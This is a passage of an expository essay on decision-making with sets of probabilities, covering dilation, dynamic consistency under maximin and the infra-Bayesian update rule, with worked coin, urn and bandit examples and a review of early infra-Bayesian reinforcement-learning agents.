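The economist Truman Bewley proposed an additional rule that would prevent the loss, which is to keep what you have unless a change is better under every member. Zierhut (2019), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium*, finds that for preferences of Bewley's kind, updating every member by Bayes' rule guarantees dynamic consistency. But the choice then depends on what the reasoner already owns. After the first toss, a reasoner with the ticket would refuse to sell it for 0.10, and one without it would refuse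 to buy it at that price, although both are choosing between the same ticket and ten cents.

A *sophisticated* chooser keeps maximin but predicts its own later choices and takes them as given. It foresees that it would sell the ticket, so it does not buy. It avoids a sure loss but forgoes an expected gain of 0.01 under every member of the set. If the ticket cost only 0.20, the chooser would still refuse it, because it would later sell it for 0.10, and so it would forgo an expected gain of 0.30. It would pay almost that much to have the potential buyer sent away, or to be kept from seeing the first toss. Foresight also works only for offers that the chooser expects. If the buyer turns up unannounced, the chooser already owns the ticket and sells it at a loss.

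A resolute chooser, of the kind McClennen defends, buys the ticket and keeps it because that was the plan. This has an expected gain of 0.01 but violates separability, as the resolute choice did in the urn example.

The remaining option is to change the credal set. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, use rectangularity, the condition from the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider that Hill's result requires. Let q be the probability of heads on the second toss after heads on the first, and r the probability after tails. Since the first coin is fair, P(H2) = (q + r)/2. In the original set, q = 2p and r = 1 − 2p, so q + r = 1 and P(H2) is always 1/2. A rectangular set must allow every value of q with every value of r, so P(H2) can be anything from 0 to 1.

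Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the set is rectangular, the choices that are best by maximin after each observation also form the best plan at the start. The conflict disappears because the reasoner would now refuse the ticket at any price above zero, but it would refuse even if nobody were going to offer to buy the ticket back. It has had to give up its precise starting belief that the second coin is fair, which was the only thing it knew about that coin.

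Grünwald and Halpern also explain the conflict as a confusion between two games against a bookie. In one, the bookie chooses a member of the credal set before the first toss, and the reasoner should stick to its plan. In the other, the bookie chooses after seeing the first toss, and the reasoner should condition and then apply maximin. They conclude that there is no real inconsistency, but that the reasoner must know which game it is playing. In the coin example, this favours keeping the ticket. A bookie who chose after the first toss could pick p = 0 after heads and p = 1/2 after tails, and the second coin would then never land heads. A reasoner that knows the second coin is fair can therefore rule out such a bookie.

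### Paying to avoid evidence

Even a reasoner that escapes the sure loss may be willing to pay to stay ignorant, as the sophisticated chooser is. Good's theorem of 1967 says that a precise reasoner never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Pedersen and Wheeler trace the idea back through Savage to unpublished work by Frank Ramsey. Let a be the best option without the evidence. After any observation x the reasoner can still choose a, so

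Σ P(x) max_b E[u(b) | x] ≥ Σ P(x) E[u(a) | x] = E[u(a)].

The left side is the expected utility of looking first and then choosing the best option *b*, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing *a* without looking.

*When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern 2014) describes a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor has no idea which. Suppose the probability of tuberculosis is 1/3 and a wrong diagnosis carries a loss of 1. Without the address, the doctor diagnoses flu, with an expected loss of 1/3. Learning the address, whatever it is, dilates the probability of tuberculosis to [0, 1]. To minimise the worst-case expected loss, the doctor must then toss a fair coin between the diagnoses, which has an expected loss of 1/2. A doctor who foresaw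 this would accept a loss of up to 1/6 to avoid hearing the address.

Grünwald and Halpern show that, by the same standard, the doctor's best plan in advance is to hear the address and ignore it. That plan has an expected loss of 1/3 under every member of the credal set. No other plan can have a lower worst case, because the address and the disease are independent under one member, and every plan has an expected loss of at least 1/3 under that member. The result requires that the credal set allow every possible link between address and disease, and that the loss from a mistake not depend on the address. Suppose instead that someone sees a 0 or a 1 and must guess another digit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the loss from a wrong guess is 1 when the two digits match and 2 when they differ, using the observation lowers the worst expected loss from 1 to 2/3.

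A reasoner that can commit to a plan never needs to pay to avoid evidence, since it can plan to ignore what it learns. Free evidence therefore can't lower the worst-case value of its best plan. It does harm only when the reasoner will reapply maximin after seeing it. Grünwald and Halpern prefer to apply maximin to the whole plan, which amounts to resolute choice and likewise gives up separability.

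Others blame maximin itself. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), include it among the decision rules that can lead a reasoner to pay to avoid information. According to Pedersen and Wheeler, Seidenfeld advises rejecting the rule and keeping dilation. They add that the problem also arises for a precise reasoner whose probabilities do not add up over infinite partitions.

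In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016), Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele accept that Good's theorem does not carry over to credal sets. They prefer decision rules that permit a reasoner to avoid free evidence over rules that require the reasoner to avoid it. In the doctor's case, maximality is permissive. After hearing the address, the doctor may make either diagnosis, and some ways of using the address have an expected loss below 1/3 under some members of the credal set and above 1/3 under others. So the doctor may listen, or may pay a small fee not to. This permission is easier to defend than a duty to pay, although someone who thinks it is always irrational to pay to avoid free evidence will object to both.

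Good's theorem also guarantees less than it may seem to, because it calculates the value of evidence using the reasoner's own distribution. Grünwald and Halpern tested a Bayesian who adopts a uniform prior for convenience when the observation is in fact irrelevant to the outcome. The outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the loss is 1.4 for wrongly predicting 1 and 1 for wrongly predicting 0. Always predicting 0 has an expected loss of 0.5. After seeing four earlier cases, the Bayesian reads a pattern into the data and predicts 1 about 35% of the time, for an expected loss of about 0.57. The disadvantage disappears with more data.

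### The charge against precise reasoners

A precise reasoner with a false belief can do much worse than that. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) uses an example called "Dutch Booking Bayesians" to argue for infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that works with sets of distributions. In the example, a powerful predictor, Omega, will ask someone one of two yes-no questions. The answer to each is yes with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The person can bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1.

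Bob is a Bayesian who thinks he has an even chance of being right, so he expects to gain 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 and bets. But Omega knows the answers and can predict Bob's bets. If Bob would be wrong about either question, Omega asks that one. He would be right about both only a quarter of the time, so on average he gets

1/4 × 1.1 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475.

Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that includes every way Omega might choose the question. Any bets she might make have a negative expected payoff under some member of the set, so by maximin she refuses to bet and gets 0.

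Bob loses only on average, although Gelb describes his loss as sure. He wins 1.1 a quarter of the time, whereas the reasoner with the ticket lost 0.39 in every state. Over many rounds Bob would almost certainly have a net loss, but if his prior gave Omega's trick any nonzero probability, he would also learn from losing three bets in four.

Bob's loss also depends on his false belief that Omega's choice of question is independent of the answers. Omega chooses the question because Bob will get it wrong. Gelb replies that Bob could avoid the loss only by dropping the assumption that his bet does not influence the true answer, and so accepting an odd causal structure. But his bet can be evidence about the answer without causing it, because Omega's selection links the two. If Bob treats it as evidence and thinks that Omega selects questions this way with probability s and otherwise picks one at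 random, his expected gain is 0.05(1 − s) − 0.475s. This is negative once s exceeds about 0.095, so a precise reasoner with a modest suspicion of Omega would refuse to bet.

The example has more force against a precise reasoner that considers only what its bet can cause. Once Omega has asked a question, such a reasoner gives yes a probability that does not depend on how it bets. Either yes or no must have a probability of at least 1/2, so one of the bets always has an expected gain of at least 0.05. Ingrid's credal set does not commit her to any such probability. But if she could toss a coin that Omega could not predict, and bet yes on heads and no on tails, she would have a 1/2 chance of being right under every member of the set. She would then bet under maximin, and Bob could profit in the same way.

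Ingrid's credal set protects her from Omega but not from the trade with the two coins. If she updated each probability function in the set and chose by maximin at each step, she would buy the ticket for 0.49 and sell it for 0.10, even though she had no false beliefs about the coins.

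## How infra-Bayesian updating keeps later choices in line with the plan

Infra-Bayesian agents such as Ingrid use a different update rule from elementwise conditioning. Under this rule, an agent that planned to keep the two-coin ticket does keep it.

Infra-Bayesianism is meant for agents that cannot describe their environment completely. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, point out that the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. But the real world contains the agent itself, and perhaps other agents even more complex than itself, so no hypothesis the agent can compute will describe it exactly. The agent may still learn that its environment has some property, for example that every second bit is 0. A hypothesis is therefore a credal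 set containing every distribution with that property. The agent chooses its plan by maximin.

An agent can have many such hypotheses and an ordinary prior over them, which limits its pessimism. Suppose one hypothesis allows a meteor to kill the agent whatever it does. That hypothesis lowers every plan's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which plan the agent chooses.

### The update rule

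Suppose one member of a credal set gave an observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. Elementwise conditioning treats the two alike afterwards, although the first predicted the observation much better. The infra-Bayesian rule keeps this difference by not scaling the distributions back up to 1. Each distribution becomes a *measure*, a set of non-negative weights that need not add up to 1. Here the weights add up to 0.5 for the first member and 0.01 for the second.

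By itself this would make matters worse. An option that now pays 1 for certain would score 0.5 under one member and 0.01 under the other, so maximin would concentrate on the member that gave the observation the lower probability. That member's score is low because it gave 99% probability to other observations, and the calculation leaves out what the plan would have earned if one of those had occurred. The rule therefore adds this missing amount, the *off-branch value*, as a constant.

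The agent's state is thus a set of pairs (m, b), where m is a measure over outcomes and b is a number. If a plan yields utility f(x) in outcome x, on a scale from 0 to 1, its score is

V(f) = the minimum over all pairs (m, b) of Σ m(x) f(x) + b.

At the start, each member P of the credal set becomes the pair (P, 0), and V is just the lowest expected utility. Let g(x) be the utility that the agent's plan yields in outcomes outside L. When the agent observes L, each pair changes as follows:

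(m, b) → (m restricted to L, b + Σ m(x) g(x)), summing over the outcomes x outside L.

Finally, the agent rescales the set. Let V₀ be the new score of getting 0 for certain, and V₁ the new score of getting 1 for certain. The agent subtracts V₀ from every constant and then divides every measure and constant by V₁ − V₀, so that getting 0 for certain scores 0 again and getting 1 for certain scores 1.

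With a single distribution P, the update is Bayes' rule. Let c be the off-branch value. The restricted measure has total weight P(L), so V₀ = c and V₁ = P(L) + c. Subtracting c removes the constant, so what the plan would have earned off the branch has no effect. Dividing by P(L) then turns the restricted measure into P(x | L).

When there are several distributions, the off-branch value usually differs between them, but the agent must subtract the same number from each, which leaves some pairs with a positive constant. The agent also divides every measure by the same number, even if the distributions assigned different probabilities to L, so some of the measures may not add up to 1. The result is therefore not always a set of probability distributions.

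Appel and Kosoy now describe this notation as obsolete and recommend Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), which uses losses between 0 and 1 instead of utilities. Gelb replaces the pairs with "contributions", which are measures whose weights add up to at most 1, and the agent minimises its highest expected loss. Any missing weight adds no loss, so it counts as a guarantee of the best outcome. A contribution with total weight 0.7 is therefore equivalent to a pair with the same measure and a constant of 0.3. The older notation has the advantage of showing the off-branch value as a separate number.

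### COPY and REVERSE HEADS

Appel and Kosoy motivate the rule with an example. An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent is in one of two environments and has no probability for either. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

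| Says after heads | Says after tails | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | Tails | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Heads | Tails | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Heads | Heads | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tails | Heads | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" however the coin lands. If it lands heads, then under elementwise conditioning "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and "tails" is worth 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The lowest value of each answer is 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer "tails", as it had planned.

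The infra-Bayesian agent also counts what its plan would have earned after tails. In COPY it would have got 1 with probability 0.5, which gives a constant of 0.5. In REVERSE HEADS it would have got 0.5 with probability 0.5, which gives 0.25. Before rescaling, the scores are

"tails": min(0.5 × 0 + 0.5, 0.5 × 1 + 0.25) = 0.5

"heads": min(0.5 × 1 + 0.5, 0.5 × 0 + 0.25) = 0.25.

The two plans had these same values at the start. Rescaling changes them to 0.5 and 0, and "tails" is still the better choice. The measures for both environments now add up to 1, but COPY keeps a constant of 0.5.

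The agent could break this tie in favour of the plan, but the tie arises only because Appel and Kosoy don't let the agent randomise, since its environment might be able to read or influence its random numbers. With a private source of randomness, the best plan is to say "tails" after tails and to say "heads" a quarter of the time after heads, which guarantees 0.625. After seeing heads, an agent that used the infra-Bayesian scores would still say "heads" a quarter of the time, but one that used elementwise conditioning would say it half the time, which lowers the guarantee for the whole plan to 0.5.

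### The ticket on the second coin

The same calculation works for the ticket that pays 1 if the second coin lands heads. Recall that p is the probability that both coins land heads, and can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The agent has bought the ticket, planning to hold it whatever happens, and the first coin lands heads. Under the member with parameter p, the remaining measure gives weight p to heads on the second toss and 1/2 − p to tails. Had the first coin landed tails, the ticket would have paid with probability 1/2 − p, counted from the start, so this is the off-branch value. The scores before rescaling are

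hold: p + (1/2 − p) = 1/2 for every p

sell for 0.10: 0.10 × 1/2 + (1/2 − p) = 0.55 − p, which is 0.05 at worst.

The agent holds the ticket because the members that make it look bad after heads also make it look good after tails, and the constant includes this in the calculation. By symmetry, the agent also holds the ticket if the first coin lands tails, so it never takes the sure loss of 0.39.

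In this case V₀ is 0 and V₁ is 1/2, so rescaling doubles both scores. The ticket now scores 1, the same as a certain dollar, so the agent would refuse to sell it for less. This score means that, if the agent is going to hold the ticket after tails, holding it after heads improves the worst case as much as a certain dollar would. The updated numbers describe how a choice fits into a plan and are not credences, so a score of 1 does not mean the agent has become sure that the second coin will land heads.

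Dilation still occurs under this rule. If the agent divides each measure by its total weight, it gets the same probabilities as elementwise conditioning, and these still range from 0 to 1. The agent is just as uncertain about the second coin as it was under elementwise conditioning, but it no longer sells because of that uncertainty.

### What the consistency result proves

Let V(f, g) be the score, before the observation, of a plan that yields f if L happens and g otherwise. Let V_L(f) be the rescaled score of f after the agent observes L. It follows from the definition of the update that

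V(f, g) = V₀ + (V₁ − V₀) V_L(f).

V₀ and V₁ depend on g but not on f, so the update is dynamically consistent, meaning that if two plans differ only in what they do after L, the one that scores higher at the start also scores higher after L. As long as the agent's plan stays the same, learning several things in turn also leaves it in the same state as learning them all at once.

The update fails when V₁ = V₀. This happens when a pair that gives L no weight also has the lowest off-branch value, so nothing the agent does after L can improve its worst case. Bayes' rule fails in a corresponding way when the event being conditioned on has probability zero.

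The result assumes that the agent uses maximin both before and after the observation. It also takes as fixed what the agent would do in the other branches, which can change what it chooses in the current one. Suppose the agent's plan was to sell the ticket for 0.10 if the first coin landed tails. The off-branch value is then 0.05 under every member. After heads, selling scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, and holding scores p + 0.05, which is 0.05 at worst. So the agent sells after heads too, and it loses 0.39 for certain. The update rule keeps an agent to its plan whether or not the plan was good. An agent avoids this loss by comparing whole plans at the start and choosing to hold in both branches.

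The rule also gives up separability, because the best choice at a node depends on branches that did not occur. In Hammond's version of Ellsberg's urn, the agent learns that the ball is not yellow and then bets on red or black. Let b again be the probability of black. If yellow would have paid nothing, the off-branch value is 0, so red scores 1/3 and black scores b, which may be as low as 0. If yellow would have paid 1, the off-branch value is 2/3 − b, so black scores b + 2/3 − b = 2/3 and red scores 1 − b, which may be as low as 1/3. The agent therefore bets on red in the first tree and on black in the second, as it planned, although the subtrees after it learns the ball is not yellow are identical.

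Infra-Bayesianism rejects one of the premises of Hammond's theorem, consistency in subtrees, so it is compatible with the theorem. Resolute choice rejects the same premise and leads to the same behaviour here. Unlike a resolute chooser, an infra-Bayesian agent has a state from which it can recompute the planned choice at each node.

### Earlier rules for updating with maximin

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had proposed in 1993 updating preferences by fixing an outcome h for the branch that did not occur. To compare two options after learning L, the reasoner asks which it would have preferred at the start if both had paid h outside L. Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, explains that a reasoner with a single distribution gets the same answer for every h, but one averse to unknown probabilities may not. Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured setting h to the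 best possible prize, as if the reasoner were disappointed that L happened. With a credal set, this means keeping only the distributions that gave L the highest probability and applying Bayes' rule to those.

The infra-Bayesian rule has the same form but replaces h with what the plan would have earned. This affects the result in both examples. Every member of the two-coin set gives heads on the first toss a probability of 1/2, so Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule discards none of them. It therefore agrees with elementwise conditioning, and the reasoner sells the ticket at a loss. With the urn, their rule keeps only the member in which no ball is yellow, so the reasoner bets on black in both trees. This choice breaks the plan in the tree where yellow pays nothing, whereas elementwise conditioning breaks it in the other tree. Any fixed h has this problem, because the reasoner then makes the same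 choice in both trees although the plans differ.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, found dynamically consistent update rules for maximin more than a decade before infra-Bayesianism. Under these rules, the reasoner applies Bayes' rule to only some members of the credal set, and which ones depends on the plan and the available options. In their example, with the colours changed to match the urn above, the probability of black lies between 1/4 and 5/12. If the reasoner learned that the ball is not yellow and updated every member, the probability of red would lie between 4/9 and 4/7. Their rules allow the range from 1/2 to 4/7 if yellow would have paid nothing, and from 4/9 to 1/2 if yellow would have paid 1.

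These ranges overlap only at 1/2, and Hanany and Klibanoff remove that overlap by adding a third option that pays 19/36 whether the ball is red or black. The best plans do not change, but the permitted range for red becomes 19/36 to 4/7 in one tree and 4/9 to 17/36 in the other, so no updated credal set can support both plans. Hanany and Klibanoff's reasoner still has a set of probabilities after updating, which an infra-Bayesian agent may not, but it has to accept different probabilities in the two trees on the same evidence.

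### Why the earlier plan should count

One reader of Appel and Kosoy's introduction asked why the past self, who cares which answer the agent gives after heads, should be right and the present self, who is indifferent, wrong. The reader also changed the example to give the present self a preference, so that in REVERSE HEADS, saying "heads" after heads pays 0.1 instead of 0. Once the coin has landed heads, saying "heads" guarantees 0.1 and saying "tails" guarantees nothing. The infra-Bayesian agent still says "tails", because that plan guarantees 0.5 overall and the alternative guarantees only 0.3.

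Kosoy replied that one could say the same about Bayesianism. If priors are subjective, why should present beliefs follow from past ones by Bayes' rule? Kosoy's answer is to suppose that the past self can make later selves act as it thinks best. The past self will then want dynamic consistency, which leads to Bayes' rule for a single distribution and to the infra-Bayesian rule for a set. For the Bayesian case, *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) cites a 2002 proof by Paolo Ghirardato that conditioning is the only dynamically consistent update under expected utility.

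The comparison is imperfect, though, because a reasoner with one distribution can follow Bayes' rule and satisfy both dynamic consistency and separability, so it never has to choose between its past and present standards. A maximin reasoner sometimes does, and the fact that Bayesians keep to their earlier plans does not establish whether it should give up dynamic consistency or separability.

Kosoy's other, more specific argument is that learning theory measures an agent by the performance it can guarantee before it has seen anything, so an algorithm built to meet such a guarantee should keep judging its choices from that starting point. This is a good reason for someone designing an agent, but a weaker one for a reasoner that has already seen heads and wants to know what to do now. Kosoy also allows that an earlier self may sometimes have reason to trust a later self's reasoning over its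 own, for example when it expects to learn from computations it has not yet run.

Economists made a similar objection to consistent updating under maximin before infra-Bayesianism existed. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue that such updating makes people honour sunk costs. Suppose the reasoner with the urn can pay a small fee at the start to make yellow pay 1 instead of nothing, and then learns that the ball is not yellow. It bets on black if it paid the fee and on red if it didn't, although the fee can't be recovered and the bets are the same in both cases.

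That does look odd, but it differs from sitting through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. Planning to bet on black after paying the fee raises the reasoner's lowest expected payoff from 1/3 to 2/3, before subtracting the fee, while the film-goer gains nothing by any standard. Al-Najjar and Weinstein have a stronger objection when they say that beliefs should change only in response to facts. An infra-Bayesian agent's updated state depends on its plan as well as on what it has observed, so one can't read the whole state as a belief.

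### The first infra-Bayesian agents

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agents that use the update rule. The agents repeatedly make the same kind of choice in simple tasks where their actions do not change the situation they face next. The theory requires an infra-Bayesian agent with a single measure to behave identically to a Bayesian agent, and the two did so in a check on four problems with two slot-machine arms.

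In another task, the chance of a reward was between 0.3 and 0.7 on the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 on the second, and could change unpredictably at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 per step. A Bayesian agent might pull either arm, depending on its prior. If it settles on the first, it can fall short of the better arm by as much as 0.5 per step, compared with at most 0.3 for the infra-Bayesian agent. But Aryal and colleagues chose Bayesian priors that were certain of one extreme case, and note that a uniform prior would also have favoured the second arm.

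The infra-Bayesian agent also faced Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1. When the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, the agent took only the closed box, which is the best policy.

In the most informative task, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also carried some chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm was better, but no probability for whether the world was risky. When 99% of worlds were risky, it had a catastrophe rate of 4% and a median regret of 9.6, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows the true world. A Bayesian agent that correctly put the probability of a risky world at 99% had the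 same results. One that put it at 1% had a catastrophe rate of 65% and a median regret of about 610. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution left it with a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

None of these experiments compares the infra-Bayesian update rule with elementwise conditioning. With a single measure, both rules reduce to Bayes' rule. The arms with changing chances gave the agent nothing to learn, and in Newcomb's problem it knew everything from the start. In the trap task the agent did learn under imprecise uncertainty, but Aryal and colleagues compared it only with Bayesian agents. Its advantage over the badly informed Bayesian agent may come entirely from maximin, so an agent that combined maximin with elementwise conditioning might have done just as well. Telling the two rules apart would take a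 task like the two-coin ticket, in which the value of a choice after one observation depends on what the agent would have done after another.
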